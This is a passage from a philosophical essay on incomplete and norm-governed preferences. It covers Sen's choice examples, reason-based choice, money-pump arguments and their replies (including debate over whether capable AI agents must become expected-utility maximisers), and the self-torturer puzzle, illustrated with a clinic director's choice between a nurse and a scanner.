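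When she can take apple *a*, apple *b* or nothing, she takes *a*. If *b*, which she didn't want, is removed, she takes nothing. No ranking of the three options fits both choices, because the first requires *a* to rank above taking nothing and the second requires the reverse. Yet she follows the same clear norm both times.

A similar norm could govern the director's purchases. Suppose she prefers better scanners but thinks a clinic funded by donations should never buy the most expensive model on offer. A supplier lists a basic model at $80,000, a standard one at $100,000 and a deluxe one at $130,000, and she chooses the standard. When the supplier withdraws the deluxe model, she switches to the basic one.

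Sen concludes that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without knowing the objectives, values or norms behind them. This fits well with the idea of a unified system, in which a person answers for both her choices and the reasons behind them. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), Sen adds that preferences can depend on the process of choosing, including who does the choosing. For example, a guest who would not take the last apple herself may be delighted if her host puts it on her plate.

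A theorist can keep a single ordering by separating the norm from the preference. Bossert and Suzumura list every pair of a menu and an option that the norm forbids choosing from it. The guest's list has one pair, which forbids choosing *a* when the only alternative is nothing. She picks the option she likes best among those permitted, so the ordering that puts apples above nothing explains both choices. *Norm-Constrained Choices* (Xu 2007) treats the guest similarly, along with a person choosing among slices of birthday cake of different sizes.

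This is a natural account of what the guest is doing, since she presumably still likes apples. But it implies that her ordering represents only some of her practical commitments, while the rest limit what she may choose. The account also needs a source for the list of forbidden pairs. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restriction on the list, and say that they don't endorse every norm it could express. If a theorist could write the list after watching someone choose, he could forbid everything she didn't pick, and any behaviour would then count as following a norm.

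### Describing the outcomes more finely

The other repair keeps the norm inside the ordering by describing the options more fully. "Taking the last apple" is a different outcome from "taking an apple and leaving one behind". The guest prefers taking an apple and leaving one behind to having nothing, and prefers having nothing to taking the last apple. Her two choices then fit one ordering. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine this strategy in Sen's cases and in two others. One of these is the Allais paradox, where outcomes were redescribed to include regret, as they are here to include good manners.

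Sometimes a single preference ordering can explain seemingly inconsistent choices without including the menu in the outcomes. In another of Sen's examples, a man accepts an invitation to tea at a distant acquaintance's house, but stays home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Bossert and Suzumura point out that the man learns something about the house from the longer menu. His preferences are the same in both cases. He cares whether he is having tea in a place where people take cocaine, and that outcome can be described without mentioning the menu.

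The guest's case is harder to accommodate, because her norm depends on which other options are available. If every description of an outcome must include the menu, the number of outcomes grows quickly. With three options, each one appears on four possible menus, which makes 12 outcomes to rank. With ten options, there are 5,120. Most of these descriptions differ in ways that nobody cares about, but the theorist can find out which differences matter only by asking about the person's norms.

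The ordering also becomes much less useful as evidence. No single basket lets the guest choose between taking the last apple and taking one of two, so her choices never directly show how she ranks those outcomes. As the discussion of Allais's gambles showed, someone who may divide outcomes as finely as he likes can defend any pattern of choice. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz would still rather keep the simple rule of maximising expected utility and limit what utility can depend on, though he concedes that this may be impractical for some purposes, such as building models of regret.

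The director could make this repair by adding "while a more expensive model was on offer" to the description of a scanner, and her choices would then fit an ordering. But she can write that description only because she already has the norm, so her commitment explains the ordering.

### Reasons that produce an ordering

Franz Dietrich and Christian List have worked out how reasons could generate preferences in general. In the theory that Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, present, a motivating reason is a proposition that can affect how a person ranks the options of which it is true. "Health care is available to everyone" and "health care is cheap for me" might both be motivating reasons for a voter comparing policies. Different reasons may motivate her at different times, and for each set of motivating reasons she has a preference ordering. The theory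 has two axioms about how these orderings are related:

- **Same reasons, same rank.** If exactly the same motivating reasons are true of two options, she is indifferent between them.
- **Irrelevant reasons change nothing.** If new reasons begin to motivate her but none of them is true of either option, her preference between the two stays as it was. A diner who starts to care about Bordeaux doesn't change her ranking of two restaurants that serve no wine.

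Dietrich and List prove that a person satisfies both axioms if and only if all her orderings come from a single "weighing relation", which ranks combinations of reasons. She prefers whichever option has the higher-ranked combination of motivating reasons. In the simplest case, each reason has a number and she adds up the numbers for each option. A voter who gives 2 to universal care and 1 to cheap care will prefer a policy with only the former to one with only the latter.

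The weighing relation can run in a circle. Suppose a buyer is comparing three cars. A Monster Hummer is fast and big, a Sports Beetle is fast and green, and a Family Hybrid is big and green. When only two of these properties matter to him, he ranks speed above size, size above greenness, or greenness above speed, depending on which two. When all three matter, he likes the cars equally. Each of his orderings is transitive, and together they satisfy both axioms, yet speed outweighs size, size outweighs greenness, and greenness outweighs speed.

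The buyer could avoid noticing this circle because every car on the market has exactly two of the three features. If there were also a car that was only fast, one that was only big and one that was only green, he would have to rank those cars when all three reasons motivated him, and the circle would break. Dietrich and List call the general condition weak independence. It requires that, for every consistent combination of reasons, there is an option of which exactly those reasons are true. Under this condition, the two axioms hold if and only if a single complete and transitive ordering of combinations of reasons underlies all the buyer's preferences.

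The buyer's choices can also form a circle if, whenever he compares two cars, only the features that distinguish them motivate him. The Beetle and the Hybrid are both green, so he compares speed with size and takes the Beetle. He takes the Hybrid over the Hummer, and the Hummer over the Beetle. Someone can therefore act on good reasons in each comparison and still choose in a circle, because the options being compared affect which reasons come to mind. Dietrich and List (2016) extend the theory to such cases in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*. They also allow reasons that concern an option's relation to its context, such as being the last apple in the basket, which covers the case of Sen's guest.

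The theory doesn't settle the director's problem because it assumes that each set of motivating reasons comes with a complete and transitive ordering. If only the promise motivated her, she would prefer the nurse, and if only the number of patients did, she would prefer the scanner. When both do, the theory requires her to have some ranking of the two options, which it then represents. She has none, so the theory doesn't apply to her. In their treatment of risk, Dietrich and List likewise assume that preferences already have the expected-utility form, and show how to express them through weights on reasons. Their theorems help explain how someone's various orderings fit together, but they don't show that having reasons is enough to have an ordering.

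### What a person does when she states a preference

Dietrich and List start with reasons and derive preferences from them. Economists have more often started with what a person is disposed to choose, called the pattern her preferences, and counted something as a reason for her only if it serves those preferences. Discussing David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement*, Brandom (2011) argues in *What Do Expressions of Preference Express?* for reversing the economists' order.

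Brandom starts with two kinds of irrationality that are impossible if preferences are defined, as the economist defines them, as whatever a person's choices maximise. Under that definition, someone who chooses A over B, B over C and C over A has no preferences among the three, and lacking a preference is not irrational. Likewise, a man who smokes while insisting that he prefers to be healthy must prefer smoking. Gauthier avoided both results by allowing that people can express preferences in words as well as in choices, and that the two can conflict. Brandom then asks what makes a sentence an expression of preference rather than, say, admiration.

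Brandom holds that a statement of preference expresses a commitment. Someone who says "I prefer Bach to Brahms" commits herself to choosing Bach when the choice comes up. More exactly, someone who says she prefers A to B commits herself to a pattern of practical reasoning. If getting A requires one action, getting B requires another, and she can't do both, she is to do the first, unless another commitment competes with it. The pattern covers any pair of actions, but it binds only her. She may fail to act on it, just as people fail to keep promises, which is why we can make sense of the smoker who is committed to one thing but disposed to do another.

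If Brandom is right, some of the formal requirements on preferences follow from the unity of an agent's commitments. He holds that cyclic preferences are jointly incompatible commitments. A person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A can act on each preference without conflict when she has only two options at a time. When all three are available, she is committed to passing over each one for another, which leaves her nothing to choose. An agent who is responsible for removing incompatible commitments therefore has to give up at least one of the three preferences.

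The same does not follow for gaps in a preference ordering. A director who has never committed to choosing the nurse over the scanner, or the reverse, doesn't have two conflicting commitments. She must draw the consequences of her commitments, but those consequences don't include a ranking of the two.

A defender of the economist's approach can treat promises and duties as further preferences, as a Humean might treat the bank employee's duty to wear a necktie. Brandom replies that this makes "preference" a name for whatever gives a person a reason. The claim that all reasons come from preferences would then be true by definition and explain nothing. Gauthier held that raw preferences become reasons only after a person has considered them in light of her other attitudes and likely future experience. Brandom sees no principled basis for limiting this process to preferences, since a person could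 just as well consider what she has promised.

The economist can still reject Gauthier's amendments and define preference by choice, which makes completeness automatic. But the director's disposition to pick the nurse or the scanner may come from habit or from the order in which the brochures arrived. It completes her ranking, but her commitments do not require it, and she could not defend it by citing them.

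The same point has come up in debate about artificial intelligence. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise inferring a single utility function from people's choices and training systems to serve it. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a single scale assumes comparisons people may not have made. One alternative they mention is to represent preferences with several numbers. The director's table does this, giving three numbers for each option and no instruction for adding them.

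### What has to be added to consistency

If the director wanted preferences that maximise expected utility, she would have to add three things to a consistent system of commitments.

To have a complete preference ordering, a director must prefer one option in every pair or be indifferent between the two, even where her commitments don't decide. Choosing an option doesn't by itself settle which she prefers. As Sen observes, people often have to choose before they have finished judging, so a director who buys a scanner on the last day of the financial year may still not think it better than hiring a nurse. Her preferences must also be consistent with each other. Ten options make 45 pairs, and someone who settled each pair as it arose could easily create a cycle. Whether gaps in her preferences would leave her worse off after a series of trades is a separate question.

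**Rates of exchange between commitments.** Suppose she treats $1,000 as worth one extra patient a year, and each month's delay in hiring the nurse as worth *b* patients. Then:

- score of the nurse = 250 + 40 − *b* = 290 − *b*
- score of the scanner = 400 + 55 − 24*b* = 455 − 24*b*

The two options are equal when *b* is 165/23, or about 7.2. If a month's delay matters more than that, she should hire the nurse, and if it matters less, she should buy the scanner. At exactly 165/23 she would be indifferent, so the $500 wasted in N-minus would be enough to make the scanner better. But she doesn't prefer the scanner to N-minus, so no single value of *b* describes her attitude. The rates needn't be constant, since a twentieth month of delay could matter more than the second. But they can't be infinite, because that would restore absolute priority and violate continuity. She has promised to hire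 a nurse and is committed to treating as many patients as is safe. A person could honour both commitments for a whole career without settling on a value for *b*.

A director's rates of exchange among outcomes that are certain don't determine how she should gamble. Two directors who agree on every figure above may disagree about whether to exchange 400 extra patients for an even chance of 900 or none. Either answer can fit a utility function, but some considered attitudes to risk can't, because they violate the independence axiom. Suppose a director's norm is to guarantee some service whenever she can, and she faces Allais's four gambles with patients in place of dollars. She chooses L2 over L1, because L2 guarantees that 2,400 people get treatment. Neither L3 nor L4 guarantees anything, so she chooses L3, which offers a slightly smaller chance of treating more people. These choices violate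 independence, though she has followed one norm throughout and can give her reason for it. Mongin (2019) stresses in *The Allais paradox* that Allais meant the gambles as an argument about "the rational man", not as a report of what real people do. This director's commitments are consistent with one another, so anyone who thinks her irrational needs an argument for independence.

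## Whether gaps in preferences make an agent exploitable

The clinic director's commitments don't require her to rank the nurse against the scanner. The usual argument for ranking them anyway is that a person with gaps in her preferences can lose money for nothing.

Suppose that on Monday she has a contract with the nurse (N). A broker offers to take over the contract and supply the scanner instead (S). She doesn't prefer the nurse to the scanner, so she may accept. On Friday the broker offers to take back the scanner and return the nurse on the same terms, for a fee of $500. She doesn't prefer the scanner to having the nurse and $500 less (N-minus), so she may accept again. She then has what she had on Monday, less $500.

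A director who was indifferent between N and S would refuse the second offer, so the loss depends on the gap in her preferences. The academic with cyclic preferences preferred every trade he made, whereas the director's preferences only permit her trades. Ruth Chang suggested a scheme of this kind in 1997. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls it non-forcing and thinks it a poor way to exploit anyone. The director may well keep the scanner on Friday, and then the broker has only exchanged a scanner for a nurse.

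### From avoiding losses to maximising expected utility

The academic followed what Yudkowsky calls a dominated strategy, one that does worse than an available alternative in some way the academic cares about and better in none. Yudkowsky expects capable agents to avoid such losses, and argues that agents who avoid them will look like expected utility maximisers.

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* sets out the reasoning behind claims of this kind:

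1. Certain theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless a utility function represents its preferences.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. Therefore, a utility function will represent the preferences of such agents.

Thornley denies the first step after checking the theorems that people cite for it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage, and Jeffrey connect axioms with utility functions but don't involve losses. "Dutch book" arguments show that someone whose degrees of belief violate the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. But these arguments constrain only beliefs, and the director's beliefs may be faultless.

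The closest result is the complete class theorem, which shows that a policy for acting on observations is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities that rules out none of the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it doesn't apply to the director. Stephen Omohundro tried in 2007 to derive expected utility theory from the absence of vulnerabilities, but Thornley finds that Omohundro too overlooked completeness, by assuming that preferences without cycles would rank everything.

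That leaves money-pump arguments, whose premises are disputable. The argument for completeness is especially important because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and the standard form of independence all assume complete preferences, though his argument against cycles does not.

### Never settling for less than one turned down

Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one already turned down, and this policy protects the director. On Monday she turned down N. On Friday she remembers this, sees that N-minus is worse than N, and keeps the scanner. She gives up nothing she prefers, because she didn't prefer N-minus to the scanner.

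Thornley proves that the policy never makes her choose against her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows in advance which trades she will face, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she can either keep A or give it up and choose later between B and C. If B is worse than A, the policy makes her take C. This would go against her preferences only if she preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, C would also be worse than A. She would have foreseen that giving up A could only lead to something worse, so she would have kept it and never faced the choice between B and C.

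If she didn't know about Friday's offer, we could infer little about her preferences from her loss. People often miss gains they couldn't foresee, such as when they don't buy a lottery ticket that would have won.

The policy has the director look only backwards, but she also needs to look ahead. Suppose she starts with N-minus and can trade it for the scanner, and then the scanner for N. If she only traded for things she preferred, she would refuse the first trade and keep N-minus when she could have had N. Thornley deals with this case in a reply to *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell. Under what Thornley calls the Caprice Rule, an agent considers every utility function compatible with its incomplete preferences. It rejects a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result at least as good by all of these functions and better by at least one. It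 then picks freely among the rest. The director would reject any sequence that ended in N-minus when another ended in N.

### Petersen's proof

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) gives a general rule of this sort and proves that it prevents such losses. The agent's preferences must stay the same throughout, but otherwise need only meet Suzumura's condition that no cycle contains a strict preference. Petersen also assumes that the agent faces a finite set of possible choices, knows how they are connected, and has exact probabilities for chance events.

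The rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, has two steps. The agent first drops every available plan that is worse than another, along with any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has dropped. It then drops any remaining plan that was worse than another at an earlier point, and may follow any plan that is left. On Friday, both keeping the scanner and paying for the nurse pass the first step. But on Monday, ending up with N-minus was worse than keeping N, so the second step rules out paying for the nurse.

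Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even when its preferences permit doing so. When nothing depends on chance, an agent that satisfies Suzumura's condition is unexploitable, even if it considers only the current trade. So nobody can compel the director to lose the $500 by offering her one trade at a time.

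To be opportunistic, she needs the second step as well. If she uses both steps and considers all the plans still open to her, she will never end up with something worse than she could have had. This also holds under uncertainty, as long as the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it. That condition fails if a lender can predict whether she would repay and lends on that basis. Petersen's guarantee still applies in the lender case if she also predicts her own later choices, but only if she uses the second step too.

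### A pump that compels payment

Gustafsson agrees that the director can escape the broker, but thinks she can do so rationally only by refusing Monday's swap. Making both swaps is irrational, because she would knowingly pay for something she could have kept for free. Gustafsson argues that if her beliefs and preferences are in order, at least one of the two choices must then be irrational. It can't be Friday's, because by then she can only have S or N-minus, and she prefers neither to the other. The chance to keep N is "just a sunk cost". So Monday's swap must be irrational, and since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she will do later, this holds even if she would have kept the scanner on Friday.

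This precaution protects her from the first scheme but exposes her to another. Suppose she has the nurse, and the broker announces four offers. She can accept only one, and each time she refuses, the broker makes the next offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The nurse, with $500 wasted | Offer 2 |
| 2 | The nurse, with $1,000 wasted | Offer 3 |
| 3 | The scanner | Offer 4 |
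| 4 | The scanner, with $500 wasted | She keeps the nurse and wastes nothing |

Assume that her gap between the nurse and the scanner is wide enough that wasting $1,000 on either side doesn't close it. She reasons backwards:

- At offer 4 she has no preference, so she might take the scanner and waste $500.
- At offer 3, then, refusing might leave her with a worse deal on the scanner and can't lead to anything she prefers to the scanner. As a precaution, she would accept.
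- At offer 2 she would therefore be choosing between the nurse with $1,000 wasted and the scanner. She has no preference, so she might take either.
- At offer 1, refusing might cost her $1,000 instead of $500, and can't lead to anything she prefers to the nurse with $500 wasted. She accepts.

She has paid $500 for a nurse she could have kept by declining four times. This money pump is forcing because Gustafsson's principles rationally require her to accept the first offer.

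Thornley's policy defeats this pump too. By the fourth offer she has turned down the scanner, so she won't take the scanner with $500 wasted, and she keeps the nurse. She can therefore refuse the third offer without risk, so she no longer has that reason to pay. But the policy violates what Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. The dispute depends largely on whether that principle is true.

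Gustafsson's conclusion is about what rationality requires, while Thornley's is about whether advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. An agent that reliably follows the policy won't lose the $500, whether or not following it is rational.

Gustafsson thinks that even a limited mind can have complete preferences. A calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum, and a person can likewise have preferences about pairs she has never considered, provided that she would rank them if she compared them. The director may therefore have preferences about pairs she hasn't considered, but her preferences still have a gap between the nurse and the scanner, which she has compared without reaching a ranking.

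### Memory and history

The director has to remember what she turned down. If a deputy takes over on Wednesday and nobody mentions the nurse's contract, the deputy could pay the $500 on Friday in good conscience. Gustafsson's agents may remember everything, but he denies that a lost opportunity gives them any reason to choose differently now. An online post, *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is therefore not quite right to object that he gives them no memory at all.

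Taken literally, the policy can also be too strict for someone who didn't foresee what would happen. Suppose the director gives up the nurse for the scanner, the supplier goes bankrupt, and she can now have either N-minus or nothing. Both are worse than the nurse she turned down, so the policy forbids both. Petersen's rule is better here because it compares whole plans, including what she would do if the supplier failed. Taking N-minus could be part of an acceptable plan, provided she had thought of that possibility.

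The policy also makes choices depend on history. Suppose a second director has the same commitments but ordered her scanner in the spring and never had a nurse to give up. On Friday the broker offers both directors N-minus for the scanner. The second director may accept and the first may not, though they have the same options and care about the same things. Gustafsson would ask what the difference is, now that neither can have N. People are used to history mattering with promises, but he can explain that by counting a broken promise as part of the outcome. Having once turned down a nurse doesn't seem to be part of an outcome in the same way.

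### Whether the gaps close in practice

Once the first director has given up N, she will reliably choose the scanner over N-minus, as if she preferred it. Petersen argues that this doesn't make the gaps in her preferences merely nominal, using the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will reach the hay, but it doesn't follow that it prefers hay.

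Wentworth objected to Petersen's proof that once the agent settles on a plan, it behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so Petersen has only moved the completion to the start. This fairly describes a single sequence of choices, but no complete ranking fits the agent's choices across separate occasions. As Thornley pointed out in reply to Wentworth and Lorell, an agent following the Caprice Rule can reliably choose N over N-minus and still go either way between N and S, and between N-minus and S. Indifference can't explain this pattern, because an agent indifferent between N and S, and between N-minus and S, would also have no preference between N and N-minus.

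Surprises can close some gaps. Suppose the director gave up N thinking the matter was finished, and the broker then unexpectedly offered N-minus. A version of Petersen's rule that covers surprises would make her refuse it, even though her preferences don't settle the choice. But there is a limit. Suppose the options fall into classes, so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but none in different classes. Petersen proves that, however many surprises come, the agent will remain free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes. The nurse and the scanner, each with and without $500 wasted, form two classes, so the choice between N and S always remains open.

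The proof assumes that comparability is transitive, which is false for some options the director might be offered. She can compare both the nurse and the scanner with a version of the deal so wasteful that it bankrupts the clinic, but she still can't compare the nurse with the scanner. So the proof establishes the limit only for small variations on her options.

### Whether it pays to complete one's preferences in advance

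Wentworth once defended agents with incomplete preferences, but changed his mind after an argument from Nate Soares. In their essay, Wentworth and Lorell imagine choosing a pizza together. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but Wentworth likes anchovy least of the three and Lorell likes it best. They change the topping only when both agree, so Wentworth vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni. If both give up these vetoes, and offers of the two changes are equally common, they will eat anchovy as often as before and pepperoni in place of mushroom.

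A director who makes a swap only when every commitment favours it is in the same position as the two diners. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that she will have N-minus and get an offer of the scanner, and an 80 percent chance that she will have the scanner and get an offer of N. The numbers are invented. She could refuse both swaps, or commit herself beforehand to accept the first if it comes up and to accept the second with a probability of one in four:

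| Policy | Ends with N-minus | Ends with S | Ends with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| Commit beforehand | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The commitment leaves her chance of a scanner unchanged and replaces N-minus with N, so it is an improvement by her own preferences. She used a random draw because the second offer is four times as likely as the first, and accepting it every time would have lowered her chance of a scanner. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with gaps like hers can make a similar improvement. They conclude that such agents have an incentive to complete their preferences, and that only preferences a utility function can represent are stable.

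Thornley answers that they have considered only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, which is to refuse any trade that some part of the agent opposes. An agent that looks ahead and follows the Caprice Rule already makes the trades that turn N-minus into N. The clinic example supports this answer if the director makes her plan before she knows which offer will come. She can adopt the plan in the second row and carry it out. She never acts against a preference, and she doesn't have to start thinking that the scanner is better than N-minus.

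The example also shows what the argument needs from the agent. Wentworth and Lorell admit that the agents in their model are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts, which is odd. They suggest that a designer, or evolution, might do the far-sighted part. Thornley accepts that a designer could have reason to complete a short-sighted agent's preferences, but not in every case. Suppose that a short-sighted director picks the nurse with probability *p* and the scanner otherwise. In half of all cases, picking the scanner would have led to an offer of the nurse plus $500. In the other half, picking the nurse would have led to an offer of the scanner plus $500. Her chance of missing an improvement is

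0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5,

whatever *p* is. A designer who made her always prefer one purchase would gain nothing.

Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which trades are coming. Thornley replied that they can use probabilities instead. This seems right in principle, though it requires a lot of foresight.

Thornley concedes that even if an agent has nothing to gain by closing its preference gaps, it may also have nothing to lose, and so no reason to keep them. A person who has to justify her preferences to others has more reason to keep her gaps than an agent that merely has preferences. If the director started ranking the scanner above the nurse for no reason, her staff could ask her why, and she would have no answer.

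### Whether avoiding every loss is worth the cost

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, doubts that even very capable artificial agents will make themselves immune to money pumps. Immunity is useful only against someone who knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. The clinic's broker would need to know about the gap in the director's preferences and have a scanner to trade. Someone who wanted the clinic's $500 could more easily send it a false invoice, and having complete preferences would not protect the clinic from that.

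The drawbacks of making an agent immune to exploitation are more certain. The work of removing inconsistencies takes effort that could go into something else, such as learning to recognise a false invoice. It is also computationally intractable for an agent that represents the world in much detail to decide exactly as an expected utility maximiser would. And an agent that replaces itself with a more consistent successor may dislike the result. If the original agent's preferences are circular, the successor must lack one of them, and may then pay for a swap that the original agent thinks makes things worse.

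Many successful institutions have never become immune to exploitation. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences, yet they survive in competitive markets. Bales concludes that the disadvantages of full immunity probably outweigh the benefits. This leaves a weaker claim, that pressure to be competent will push agents some way towards maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face and where others are likely to exploit them.

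This is the most realistic part of the debate, because it concerns how often agents are exploited and how much they lose. It doesn't answer Gustafsson, who considers the likelihood of exploitation irrelevant, but it does weaken predictions about what capable agents will be like.

### A plan in place of a ranking

When the broker announces the four offers, the director could decide to keep the nurse and refuse them all. If she can rely on herself to stick to this decision, she keeps the nurse and wastes no money. If she can't, Gustafsson's reasoning applies, and she pays $500 at the first offer. A plan that she keeps therefore protects her from this loss as well as a complete ranking was supposed to.

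Edward McClennen called this kind of steadiness resolute choice. On his theory, as Petersen describes it, an agent picks the plan it likes best at the outset, assuming it will follow through, and then does so even if it later prefers to do something else. The director's case is easier because she never prefers to depart from her plan. At the fourth offer she has no preference between keeping the nurse and taking the scanner with $500 wasted, so her plan only has to settle a choice that her preferences leave open. The academic, by contrast, would have to turn down a contract he preferred to his own to keep a resolution to refuse every trade.

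Gustafsson considers resolute choice irrational in cases like the academic's. A person's preferences at the moment of choice should already reflect everything she cares about, including any value she sees in keeping to plans. If she still prefers to deviate, the plan no longer serves her ends. Saying that adopting a plan changes her preferences doesn't help, because needing new preferences to escape the pump suggests that something was wrong with the old ones.

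These objections don't apply to the director, whose kind of case Gustafsson treats separately as the "Conservative Approach". A person who takes this approach follows her plan unless she prefers not to. Gustafsson objects that if she doesn't prefer following the plan to abandoning it, it is hard to see why abandoning it would be irrational. The reason not to plan on the wasteful scanner was that the director could have had the scanner without the waste, but at the fourth offer she no longer can. Having once decided to keep the nurse is not itself a reason to keep her.

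This argument would be strong if the director had only preferences, but her decision to keep the nurse is also a practical commitment. Bratman's norm of stability requires her to have a reason to drop that commitment, and the wasteful scanner gives her none because it is no better than the nurse. Gustafsson can ask why anyone should respect that norm. Bratman's answer appeals to coordination. By the fourth offer, the director may have told the staff and drawn up the rota, so changing the plan would disrupt theirs. If nobody has relied on the plan, his answer supports a general habit of steadiness better than a duty to be steady on this occasion. Kolodny's challenge to coherence raises the same doubt.

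Unity helps the director here only if it includes stability over time. Removing incompatible commitments and drawing consequences from the rest is not enough, because on Brandom's account she may drop an intention more or less without penalty. She could keep the nurse in mind at the first offer and change her mind at the fourth, yet have consistent intentions at every moment. She would then have wasted $500 on a scanner she had just turned down at the lower price.

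Gustafsson's argument requires only that rationality would *permit* the agent to abandon her plan. Refuting it requires showing that abandoning the plan would be irrational, and the case for stability may not be strong enough to show that. But she can avoid the loss just by keeping the plan, and nobody in this debate has shown that keeping it is irrational when she has no preference for anything else. Her plan also commits her to much less than ranking the options would. Next year, with a new budget and no plan in force, she could buy the scanner without having changed her mind about anything.

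## Rational action without a complete ranking

A plan let the clinic director act without ranking the nurse against the scanner. According to two philosophical accounts, this is normal. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum starts from the ends people pursue over time, and the writer Peli Grietzer starts from practices such as mathematics and friendship. Tenenbaum's account grew out of a puzzle about a person whose choices each look sensible when considered separately.

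### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a person who agrees to wear a device that passes electric current through her body. In the passage that White (2017) quotes, the dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the steps between them are too small to feel. At the start of each week she may try out different settings. She must then either stay at her current setting or move up one and receive $10,000, and she can never move back down.

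Suppose she has reached setting 400. At 401 she would have another $10,000 and feel no different, so she turns the dial. The same reasoning applies at every setting. After 1,000 weeks, or about 19 years, she has $10 million and is in agony, and she would gladly return all the money to be back at 0. If she had stopped at setting 10, she would have had $100,000 and very little pain.

The self-torturer prefers each setting to the one before it, but she prefers the first to the last. Her preferences therefore form a cycle, and no utility function fits them. Tenenbaum and Raffman argue in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* that these preferences are quite ordinary. Most people want more money, and most would refuse any sum for years of torture. The case is meant to make us doubt that rational preferences must be transitive, so pointing out that hers are not transitive isn't enough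 to show that they are irrational.

### Whether there is a best place to stop

Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy think the self-torturer has overlooked some evidence. Suppose that during a trial period she describes one setting as "slightly painful" 96.3 percent of the time and the next as "slightly painful" 96 percent of the time, and otherwise calls them "moderately painful". She should then expect a little more pain at the higher setting, even if she can't feel the difference on any one occasion. At some point the extra pain will no longer be worth the money.

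Tenenbaum and Raffman reply that she may care only about how she feels now. They also describe a smoker whose choices contain no hidden differences. Suppose each cigarette has an independent one-in-200,000 chance of causing cancer (an invented figure). Someone who smokes 20 a day for 40 years smokes 292,000 cigarettes and has about a 77 percent chance of cancer. But every cigarette gives the same pleasure and carries the same risk, so smoking the next one is never a worse choice than smoking the last.

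Elson's *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites* defends utility maximisation by first making the self-torturer's case precise. In the model, the money from each setting adds 5 units of utility, and the pain at setting *n* subtracts about 1.333ⁿ units in total. Her net utility is 31.7 at setting 9, 32.3 at setting 10 and 31.4 at setting 11, so she should stop at 10. By setting 16 she is worse off than when she started.

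A real person has no such figures, so nobody can say which turn is the first that isn't worth the money. Elson compares this with the paradox of the heap. If taking one grain from a heap of sand always left a heap, five grains would be a heap. So the claim that it always does must be false at some point, though it sounds right and nobody can say where it fails. Elson argues that "one more turn is always worth the money" is false in the same way, so a person who maximised utility would stop before the end. If Elson is right, the self-torturer can have a ranking after all, but nobody could state it exactly.

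Tenenbaum objects to the idea of a last permissible setting, however vague. Suppose a woman's bad back already hurts exactly as much as that setting would. A company offers her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that will make it hurt as much as the next setting up. She can't feel the difference, and she wants the money for a new kitchen. If moving past that level of pain is a mistake, she has to refuse, which seems absurd. The objection is persuasive if she really can't feel the difference. But Elson points out that the puzzle also arises when each step hurts slightly more than the last, and then it might be sensible to turn the money down.

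### Ends that take time

Tenenbaum developed the solution into a general theory in a 2020 book. He starts with what a person is doing over hours or years, whereas decision theorists start with what she prefers at a moment. In one of his examples, he daydreams on the subway all the way to work. He could have marked a paper, read a novel or moved to a slightly better seat. A strict maximiser would have to count each missed improvement against him, even though he was going to work and got there.

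Tenenbaum's theory makes two main demands. A person must take means that are together sufficient for each end she is pursuing, and she must give up or change at least one end when she realises that she can't achieve them all. The second demand requires her ends to be compatible, which is the weakest sense of coherent goals. The theory does not also require her to rank them completely.

Suppose a woman is baking a cake and listens to the radio between steps. Another minute of radio never ruins the cake, so if she always did what she preferred for the next minute, she might never get up. Tenenbaum holds that her goal of baking the cake permits her to get up even when she would prefer to keep listening. It also requires her to get up in time to finish the cake, but not at any particular minute. She could therefore be irrational over the afternoon without being irrational at any one minute.

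The self-torturer's ends are to make money and to live without much pain. The second is vague, since no exact setting marks the point at which she has too much pain. When she compares settings 400 and 401, only the money seems to matter, because no single step decides whether she lives without much pain. Tenenbaum therefore thinks that we shouldn't infer her ends from her pairwise preferences, which show what she would choose if each step were the only one, when in fact she faces a long series.

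At first she may want as much money as possible and no pain at all. Once she has the offer, she can't pursue both ends in that form, so she might settle for a significant sum and no more than a little pain. She may then stop at any setting that is acceptable on both counts. Brandom would treat her cyclic preferences as incompatible commitments. On Tenenbaum's view, her commitments are her ends, and she can make those compatible without changing her pairwise preferences.

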